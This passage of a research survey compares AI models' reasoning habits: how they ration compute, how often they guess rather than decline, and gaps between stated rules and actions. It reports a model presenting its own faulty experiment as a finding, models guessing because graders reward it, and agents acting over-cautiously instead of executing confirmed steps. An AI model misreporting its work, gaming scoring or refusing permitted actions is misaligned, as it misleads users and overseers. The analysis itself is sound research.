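The models fell short of their oracles in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. That count is weak evidence of poor rationing, because the oracle is chosen using the recorded results for each problem at each budget, and some of the successes it includes will have been lucky. The size of the loss is more informative, and without tools it averaged 1.16 problems out of six. With the looser budget, an equal split also beat at least three of the six models, although that comparison favored the equal split because it counted a problem as solved if any recorded run had succeeded within the problem's share of the budget.

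A model that writes one long response may lose track of how many tokens it has used. This can't fully explain the losses, because models that could see how many actions they had left also had them. Those models' losses were smaller than without tools in 27 of 36 matched comparisons.

General ability did not reliably predict the losses. Pairs of models with similar scores on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks differed in the share they lost by 10 to 21 percentage points on average across the twelve types of contest. Pairs with less similar scores differed by 12 to 19 points. The largest difference between models within two index points of each other was 60.6 percentage points. The researchers had index scores for only five models, so a moderate relationship between ability and allocation remains possible.

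Some of the budgets were also too small to test planning. On abstract reasoning with tools and the tight budget, GPT-5.5 lost 63 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3 per cent, but GPT-5.5 had only two paid actions for all six problems, and Claude had one. Without tools, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract problems. The budgets were this small because the researchers had turned off reasoning for both models, as neither company's interface shows the model's reasoning in full. These results therefore don't measure how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ration their reasoning tokens.

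### Newer models

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 125 visual puzzles that people solve by clicking and dragging. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, solved 74.1 per cent of the puzzles, while people solved 94.1 per cent. The stronger models did not think more than the weaker ones overall, but they spent more of their thinking on the hard puzzles.

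The strongest models therefore do use more computation on harder puzzles. But some of it may be wasted on puzzles they can't solve. Each model also worked on only one puzzle at a time, and Fan's exams and R³-Bench did not include these models, so we don't know whether they would also be better at dividing a budget among several problems.

### Training a model to choose its effort

Kassenaar and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose how much to think at the start of each response. The first word it writes is "NoThink", "Short" or "Long". Correct answers in the two brief modes get a bonus that shrinks with every token, so "NoThink" gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, "Short" up to about 3,000 and "Long" beyond that. During training, an answer that exceeds its mode's limit counts as wrong, which stops the model from choosing a brief mode and then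 writing a long answer.

The model learned to use "NoThink" mostly on easy problems and "Long" on hard ones. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, its average response length fell by 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. The untrained model scored 80.7 per cent when given the instructions to choose a mode, so the real loss in accuracy may be nearer 2.5 points. Responses shortened by 76 per cent on school-level word problems but only 12 per cent on harder competition problems, where most questions need long reasoning.

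The method depends on problems that need different amounts of thought. In an earlier attempt with two modes, the researchers used number puzzles that the model either solved quickly or could not solve at all. Extra thinking hardly ever helped, so the model was soon using one mode for everything.

He and colleagues shortened answers and also improved accuracy. During training, their method compares the shorter half of a model's answers to each question with the longer half, and rewards whichever length is currently more accurate. After this training, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion connections used 37.7 per cent fewer tokens and scored 4.7 points higher on average. But ordinary reinforcement learning with the same limit on answer length saved 30 per cent of the tokens and gained 2 points, so the new method accounts for only part of the improvement. The result for ordinary reinforcement learning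 also shows that such training doesn't always make answers longer.

Both methods teach a model how much to think about one problem. Neither study tested whether the model also learned to choose between problems.

### Miserliness or poor allocation

A miserly model would stop early, to save tokens, on problems it could solve. The nearest example comes from R³-Bench. With the looser budget, four of the six models missed problems in the oracle's selection most often because they abandoned them after making some progress. This accounted for 67 per cent of such misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 55 per cent for GPT-5.5. The models had solved these problems on their own using no more computation than the budget allowed, so they gave up too soon. But they may have done so because they misjudged their progress, not to save tokens.

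With the tight budget, the most common reason for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models was instead that they had already used up the budget on other problems, which is the opposite of miserly.

Raising the budget from 20 to 80 per cent of normal use reduced the share lost in only 23 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that scarcity doesn't fully explain the poor allocation. Changing how models used the same budget sometimes helped a great deal. When Wang and colleagues made DeepSeek-V4-Pro try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them, its programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six. The rule improved programming scores for all three models tested, probably because a program that fails to run gives useful feedback. It didn't always help on other tasks, and one model's score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

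Letting a system decide what work is worth doing next may work better than following a fixed rule. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step for this decision, which improved three frontier models in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

People and models seem to fail in different ways. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared their attempts at the same visual puzzles. Models tended to reason longer on the puzzles that took people longer. But when people tried the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than failed ones, as we would expect if some people gave up early. Among the models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones.

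Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this comparison partly reflects differences between models, since a weaker model may both write more and fail more. In a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for models too when Wang analysed the models separately, although each made only five to eight errors. Still, the puzzle results are hard to explain if models usually fail because they save effort.

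These failures are better described as poor allocation of computation. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of resource rationality, because the model doesn't weigh the benefit of further computation against the resources it would use. The same description fits a model that uses up its budget on the first few questions and one that abandons a problem it was about to solve. Low effort settings and length penalties can also make a model stop too early, but in those cases a user or developer has chosen to save the effort. We don't know whether models allocate effort worse than people do, because neither Fan's exams nor R³-Bench compared them with people working under the same limits.

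## Whether AI models differ in thinking style apart from ability

Stanovich's three-level model separates how well people can reason from how they usually reason. If AI systems have the same separation, two equally capable models could differ in how readily they guess, check their work or accept a suggestion. Writers on AI often assume a similar separation when they compare a model's quick answers to System 1 (the popular name for Type 1 processing) and its reasoning tokens to System 2.

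### Quick answers and reasoning tokens

Like people, older models such as GPT-3 often gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, that the ball costs 10 cents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023. Models that reason step by step make fewer errors of this kind.

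Halimeh and colleagues also had six models count how often a letter occurs in a word, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. Most of the gain came from invented words, for which the models could not have memorised the answer. Similarly, a person may know 7 × 8 by heart but have to work out 17 × 28.

The labels are easy to reverse, however. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls ordinary language models System 2 machines because they produce their answers one token at a time. Roitman keeps "System 1" for specialised models that choose between fixed options in one step or a few, such as deciding whether an email is spam. These can take 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. If the same model belongs to System 1 in one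 comparison and System 2 in another, the labels describe the relative speed of two systems and reveal little about how either works.

### The three levels in a language model

The three-level model makes more specific claims than the popular version, so it is a better test of the comparison. Each level has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| Level in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
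|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (automatic responses) | The answer it gives without reasoning tokens | The same network also writes the reasoning |
| Algorithmic (reasoning capacity) | What it can work out when it writes down its steps | More effort also adds capacity |
| Reflective (goals and thinking habits) | Tendencies from training, such as checking or guessing | Providers and users also decide how much it thinks |

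The comparison is weakest at the autonomous level. Evans and Stanovich distinguish Type 2 processing from Type 1 by its need for working memory. A language model has no such division. It computes every token by passing the text so far through its network, whether it is answering quickly or reasoning at length, so longer reasoning repeats the same kind of computation more times.

The extra tokens can still help. Each one becomes part of the text that the network works from next, so a model can build on intermediate results, like a person doing a sum on paper. But the same network produces the first answer and checks it, so if it tends to misread a certain kind of question, it may make the same mistake while checking.

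Stanovich also assumes that people differ little at the autonomous level, which lets him attribute differences in reasoning to the other two levels. We can't assume this about models, because larger models and better training improve quick answers as well.

A higher effort setting can add to an AI model's capacity at the algorithmic level, because it gives the model more room to write down intermediate results. This is something like having a bigger working memory, which a person does not get by trying harder. The rise of 19 percentage points in letter counting therefore doesn't show whether the models had lacked effort or ability, and Stanovich's account depends on that distinction.

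In AI models, the reflective level is split between several parties. In people, the same mind has the habit of thinking things through and decides whether to do so now. Halimeh and colleagues point out that a model's training and configuration largely determine how much it reasons. A careless answer at a low effort setting may therefore reflect the customer's wish to save money more than any habit of the model.

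The division into two types may not be basic in people either. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes a person as if they had a language model in their head, whose only basic operation is completing patterns. In this theory, rules that people can put into words work through the current context, as a prompt does for a model, while habits that they can't easily put into words are stored in long-term memory, as training is stored in a model's connections. The theory is mainly about social norms, and it doesn't refute the experiments on time pressure and memory load. But the distinction between context and long-term memory is easier to find in a model, since a researcher can change the prompt without changing the connections.

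### More reasoning and nudges

If reasoning tokens worked as an override, more of them should make a model harder to steer. Halimeh and colleagues tested this with nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that influence people's choices without removing any options or changing prices much.

Researchers sent 3,600 AI agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent had to pick the product it preferred from a pair in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. For some agents, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. For others, it described one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they favoured, so agents unaffected by the preselection or the description would choose the favoured product half the time.

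| How the shop favoured a product | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | about 50% | about 50% |
| Selected it in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Said customers were most satisfied with it | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of preselecting a product and slightly strengthened the effect of a satisfaction label, but models differed widely. With reasoning, the share of trials in which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product fell from 84 to 48 per cent, so that nudge had essentially stopped working. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99 per cent of the time with reasoning, up from 91.

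The researchers conclude that reasoning changes what influences the agents but does not stop them from being influenced. The results fit that conclusion, but following the label is not obviously a mistake. Other customers' satisfaction is a reason to choose a carton of milk if you know little else about it, and an agent that thinks for longer may be giving that reason appropriate weight. Keeping whatever the shop has selected is harder to defend, because the agents were told to pick what they preferred, though an agent with no preference loses nothing by it. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning changes what a model responds to, but weaker evidence about whether it makes the model more or less rational.

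Effort is a poor measure of a model's thinking style. In the original experiment with people, enjoyment of effortful thinking was only slightly and inconsistently related to how they responded to nudges. Switching on a model's reasoning had a clearer effect, but that is the effect of a setting, and it doesn't show what the model tends to do at the same setting as its rivals.

### How often models guess

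A better candidate for a disposition is what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. It can say so, or it can guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions on subjects including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

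A rate of 59 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and mostly declined the rest. It is not the percentage of the model's answers that are false.

The rates below come from October and November 2026. The other column gives each model's score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum.

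| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the top three models within a few points of each other, yet their guessing rates range from 11 to 59 per cent. The index partly depends on guessing, because avoiding wrong answers on the test that measures guessing counts for 5 per cent of it. That could give Gemini 4 Carbon an advantage of about two points over Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than its whole lead in the index.

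The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon (about 65 per cent against 59) but also gets more than three times as many wrong (about 17 per cent against 5).

Another pair of models differs even more. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 166 on a different index of general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent of the factual questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22 per cent wrong. Its guessing rate is nearly 70 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

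A model with little ability can also decline questions it might get wrong. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This result is also a reason to be cautious about the measure, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate but be useless.

These differences could reflect ability rather than willingness to guess, because a model must be able to identify the questions it would get wrong in order to decline only those. Claude Opus 5.5 might guess because it is overconfident, whereas a model with the same attitude to risk but a more accurate view of its own knowledge would decline. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model how sure it is of each answer. If it gives a wrong answer and puts its chance of being right at 20 per cent, it is knowingly guessing, but if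 it puts the chance at 90 per cent, it has misjudged its own knowledge.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes guessing to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so even a model that knows very little scores higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

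Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same point and adds that the incentive also affects the companies that train the models. A company that wants to lead the rankings has a reason to train its model to attempt everything.

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose that a right answer still earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a level of confidence that the grader chooses. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect:

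*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's probability of being right, *p*, is greater than the grader's threshold, *t*. If the grader sets *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. A model that is 90 per cent sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering. One that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6 points on average, so it should decline. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and declining have the same expected score.

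The penalty also changes which model looks better. These scores use the estimates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, per 100 questions:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 59 | 65 |
| 1 point | 50% | 54 | 48 |
| 3 points | 75% | 45 | 13 |

The last row is a little unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, which might have declined more questions if it had been told that each error would lose three points. But it shows that what counts as better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who asked. Someone looking for ideas to check may want every guess, while someone looking up the dose of a medicine probably wants a confidence threshold well above 75 per cent.

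So a high guessing rate is not always irrational. A model can be epistemically rational, with confidence that matches the evidence, and still give an answer that is probably wrong. Whether it should give that answer is a question of instrumental rationality, which depends on the goal. If training never penalized errors, a model that guesses has learned to do what training rewarded, but the user, who is harmed by errors, had a different goal.

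Some graders have begun to penalize errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10 per cent of its main index on accuracy in the factual test and 5 per cent on not giving wrong answers. A company can therefore no longer raise its model's score on that index by making it guess every answer it doesn't know.

### First attempts at real work

Willingness to guess at a fact is a narrow thinking disposition. People also have broader ones, such as the habit of looking for another explanation or returning to a first draft. Epoch AI, a research group, has some evidence on these broader habits in models. It gives models the kind of work its own staff do, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and grades the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee.

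*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. The paper counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

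GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that looks like a failure of reflection. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have asked whether the set-up was to blame. GPT-6 Astra can surely understand that a model needs enough tokens to answer, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the mistake.

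*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of newer models run in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the tests' criteria, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested reached the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

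The two models seem equally able, so the 17-point difference between them could come from thinking style. But Hong describes relying on first attempts as a fault of the models in general, so it could explain the difference only if GPT-6.2 Astra did this more than the other model.

Models with equal overall scores can also have unequal abilities. Lee breaks down the scores of the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If Epoch's tasks draw more on one model's skills, that model will do better without having better habits. There are also few tasks, only 11 in the October round, so one or two bad results could change the average a good deal.

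An experiment could show how much of the difference is habit. Epoch could require both models to write a second version, list other explanations for each result and compare the two drafts. If GPT-6.2 Astra then caught up, it had the ability and wasn't using it. If the gap stayed at 17 points, the models probably differ in what they can do. Without such a test, the guessing rates are much better evidence for dispositions than the results on real work. The differences in how equally capable models divided their computation on R³-Bench also suggest that models differ in disposition.

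### Changing a model's habits

Training can greatly change a model's tendency to guess between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI changed many other things too, and the newer model is more capable. But its greater ability probably does not explain most of the drop, because equally capable models differ so much in how often they guess.

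A developer can change a model's thinking style by changing the reward and training it again, then give every user the new version at once. Users can also influence it by stating in the prompt how serious a wrong answer would be. People can't be retrained this way, because their habits of thought come from years of schooling, work and company, and a teacher can't go back and change what earned praise. The short training that helped people with base rates did not make them more careful in general.

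Later training can reverse a change that earlier training made quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59 per cent, higher than its predecessor's, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions between the two measurements. A model that learns to decline factual questions may also still guess about other things, such as whether its experiment worked.

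Some evidence suggests that more capable models are more rational overall. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wide range of problems designed for people, including ones on base rates and the conjunction fallacy. Larger models were generally more rational on these tests. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, but they varied widely in ability, which makes this a fairer test of the small-gap view than a comparison of the few best models.

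Zhou and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking. A model's answers are weaker evidence of its habits than its guessing rate, which is based on what it did. A model is trained on so much writing about good thinking that it can give the approved answers whatever it does in practice.

Greater ability alone does not seem to make a model more rational about guessing, but it does reduce the number of wrong answers. Suppose a model guesses on half of the questions it can't answer correctly. If its accuracy is 60 per cent, it will give 20 wrong answers in every 100. If its accuracy rises to 80 per cent, it will give only 10, although it guesses as readily as before. Users would see a more reliable model, but it would still give wrong answers to half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

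## Whether AI systems apply the rules they can state

Few of a language model's errors should come from not knowing a rule, but it is less certain that models apply the rules they can state. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time but often failed to apply a concept they had just defined, a problem researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

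Suppose a model can state Bayes' theorem but answers "95 per cent" to the virus problem. It may not have recognised that the question calls for the theorem, which would be a failure of detection. It may have begun the calculation and lost track of a number, as people do when their working memory is full. Or it may have worked out that the answer is 2 per cent and still answered 95 per cent, which is more like a failed override, as with the jelly beans.

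### Choosing between slot machines

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small and now old model, on a kind of slot-machine problem. On each of 50 turns, the model pressed one of several coloured buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own average, which the model wasn't told, and the aim was to collect as much as possible. A player who sticks with the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying the others uses up turns.

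A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payout so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus shrinks with every press. In a simple version, it is 1 ÷ √(number of presses). A button that has averaged 0.6 over 16 presses scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A button that gave 0.3 on its only press scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so it is chosen over the first. An untried button has an infinite score, so following the rule means trying every button at least once.

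The researchers told the model to write out the rule, compute the scores and act on them. In its reasoning, the model identified the right button 87 per cent of the time (89 per cent according to an appendix), but it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Those two buttons can differ only while some button is still untried, so the model's main failure was leaving buttons untried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule.

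The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of the model, rewarding them for their payouts. Both then lost less by pressing inferior buttons, and the smallest tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for pressing new buttons during training raised the share tried from 50 to 70 per cent. But the researchers had measured the gap between reasoning and choice only in the larger model, so these results are stronger evidence that training improves exploration than that it brings choices closer to reasoning. Training the smallest model to copy the rule's choices brought it close to the rule's own performance, whether or not the examples included any reasoning, so a model can evidently follow a rule without stating it.

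*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options on a model with 7 billion connections. When the model's reasoning was correct, it made the correct choice 41.6 per cent of the time before it was trained to read research papers efficiently, and 50.3 per cent afterwards. But even after training, its reasoning was correct on fewer than one turn in five, so it hardly counts as a model that could work out what to do.

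### Deciding against a stated rule

Poker allows a closer look at where reasoning and choice come apart. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had AI agents write down their chance of winning each hand, known as their equity, and the price of staying in:

pot odds = cost of calling ÷ (pot + cost of calling)

The agents then restated a rule before announcing a decision. The rule was to fold if their equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

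Wang analysed 653 decisions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not make the move this rule prescribes. The agent had badly misjudged its equity in 37.8 per cent of them, and another 28.8 per cent were close calls. In the remaining 218 decisions (33.4 per cent), it stated plausible numbers and the right rule but chose a different move. For example, with an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, it should have raised, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Of these 218 decisions, 99.5 per cent were more cautious than the rule prescribes.

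The agent had just written the rule down, so missing knowledge can't explain this. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, cut such decisions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of the total. So in many cases it could have followed the rule but didn't.

It is less clear that the agent should have followed the rule. A player can use pot odds to decide whether a call is worth its price, but not whether to raise. When there is nothing to call, the pot odds are zero, and a player following the rule would raise with almost any hand. Some of the agent's departures from the rule may therefore reflect better knowledge of poker. Because the rule requires so many raises, there are also few ways to break it except by being cautious, which makes the 99.5 per cent figure less surprising.

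The agent's move conflicted with its announced decision only 0.7 per cent of the time. When Wang used a program to guess the decision from the agent's free-form reasoning, the apparent conflict rate rose to 26.4 per cent, because the reasoning often mentioned several possible moves. Studies that rely on such guesses can easily exaggerate the gap between what an agent says it will do and what it does.

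*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent in a simple grid world correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but moved that way anyway. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common the error is.

In medicine, the gap looks fairly small. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. This often happened when the guidelines allowed two or three treatments. The model would list the right one and then ask for more information instead of choosing.

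These figures are probably too high, because a model that lists three treatments may mention the right one without having concluded that it is right. They are also small compared with the models' other failures. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap, but it answered only about 31 per cent of the questions correctly, so the gap accounts for roughly an eighth of its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but mainly because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

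### Not noticing that a rule applies

A model can also know how to check something but not do it unless asked. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of science questions with flaws that make them unanswerable. In one, some decks of cards contain 543 clubs. Jake has 561 clubs from those decks and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated that the decks now contain 93 clubs (543 − 561 + 111), although nobody can take 561 cards from 543. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 identified the flaw.

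The table gives the percentage of flawed questions in which two models recognised the flaw:

| What the researchers asked for | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 34.9 | 10.8 |
| An answer, or the reason none is possible | 48.6 | 40.1 |
| Whether the question has a problem | 88.1 | 95.0 |

This closely resembles detection failure in people, who often judge an argument by its logic only when someone tells them to. But every question in the test was flawed, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. Some of the success in the last row may come from the suggestion that something was wrong. Both models are also old.

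The cancer study tested newer models. Some of its questions required a model to see that a patient now belonged under a different part of the guidelines, for instance because breast cancer had spread to the brain. Of these questions, 77.2 per cent were not fully solved by any of the nine models, compared with 21.7 per cent of questions about choosing between treatments within the same part of the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble judging which set of rules applies. If so, failing to detect which rules apply is a much bigger problem than failing to act on a conclusion. The models might instead not know these parts of the guidelines well, which researchers could check by naming the relevant part and asking again.

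Running code does little to help a model detect flaws, because the model has to recognise that a check is needed before it can write a program to do it. Training can help. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers and its own judgments of whether questions were flawed. It then recognised 67.8 per cent of the flaws without a hint, up from 10.8 per cent, and did about as well as before on a set of hard science questions. This training used examples of checking rather than rewards for good outcomes. If every question in training has an answer, such rewards might discourage a model from objecting to flawed questions, just as they can encourage guessing.

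### Losing the thread

Code is most useful when a model can state a procedure but can't keep track of the steps. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model may write a correct program for a problem and then make mistakes when it works through the same steps itself. Running the program on a computer avoids these mistakes.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) measured a similar failure in fast models that choose between fixed options without writing any reasoning. Each of the 1,200 test cases had a log of events and four numbered rules. The model had to apply the first rule whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. This required it to find the relevant facts in the log and combine them in the right order.

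The researchers also asked about each fact separately. They then repeated the task with the model's own answers added to the log, and again with a correct list of the facts and no log. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two fast systems and for GPT-6.1, which reasoned before answering:

| System | Log only | Log plus its own answers | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 96.8 | 100 |
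| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 79.7 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 100 |

The two fast systems could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when they had to do both at once. JEV would skip a rule that applied and use a later one, or act on a fact that no rule mentioned. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's own answers, the resulting choice was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

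GPT-6.1 failed in a different way. It made 86 errors, but it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of them, about 2 per cent of all cases. Most of the others came from misreading the log, which would mislead even a program that applies the rules perfectly. At least when the rules are few and explicit, a recent reasoning model rarely misapplies them.

### Training on outcomes and newer models

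Training that rewards correct outcomes should discourage a model from reasoning well and then answering badly, because sound reasoning gets no reward if the final answer is wrong. The available comparisons fit this but are indirect. In the poker study, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason before answering, acted against its own stated rule in 3.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two models differ in many other ways.

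*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two versions of the same model, Qwen3-235B, on tasks that required an outside tool. The measure was:

excess of knowing over acting = share of cases where the model knew it needed a tool but didn't use one − share where it used one without knowing that it needed to

This excess was 42.6 percentage points in the ordinary version and 2.0 in the version that reasons first. The drop of about 40 points is large enough to take seriously, though a difference near zero can hide errors that cancel out. The reasoning version also had different training as well as more time to reason, so either could explain the drop.

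On Li and colleagues' wider set of tasks, GPT-6.1 chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time. In 85 per cent of those cases, it had read all the tested facts correctly. That figure overstates the gap between knowing and doing, because in three simulated worlds, between 34 and 96 per cent of such "errors" were moves as good as the ones in the answer key. In customer service, its errors mostly came from caution. When the right step was to carry out an action, usually one the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back instead 16.7 per cent of the time.

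Longer tasks give models more chances to go wrong. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from weekly reports. All four identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. The researchers scored each model's costs on a scale where 0 matches a fixed ordering rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 matches a statistical program given the same reports and the exact probabilities behind them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so they did worse than the fixed rule even though they had identified most of the problems.

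In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, citing the 104 units already on their way. Those units were stuck behind a port it had described as congested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, although customers bought about 20 a week and 117 were already in transit.

In these cases the models failed to act well on a correct belief, but they didn't necessarily fail to apply a rule they knew. Someone who knows that a port is congested still has to work out how much to order, and the researchers deliberately gave the models no advice on strategy. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may be smaller in the strongest current models.

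## Whether AI systems inherit false beliefs and biases from human text

A model can apply what it has learned faithfully and still be wrong, because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70 per cent of passages on some question give the right answer, 30 per cent repeat a popular myth, and nothing in the earlier text indicates which is coming. For each passage, training applies a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the words that followed. A model that gives the myth a probability of 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives it only 1 per cent has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever the myth appears. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the myth about as often as people do.

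The earlier text usually gives some indication of whether a myth or the right answer will follow. A model can learn to predict the myth on a page of folk remedies and the right answer in a medical textbook. But that doesn't determine which one it will give when somebody asks a question without such context.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if the false answers came from the training text, since larger models imitate text better. The lower truthfulness of the largest models also counts against the idea that more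 capable models become more rational without any special training.

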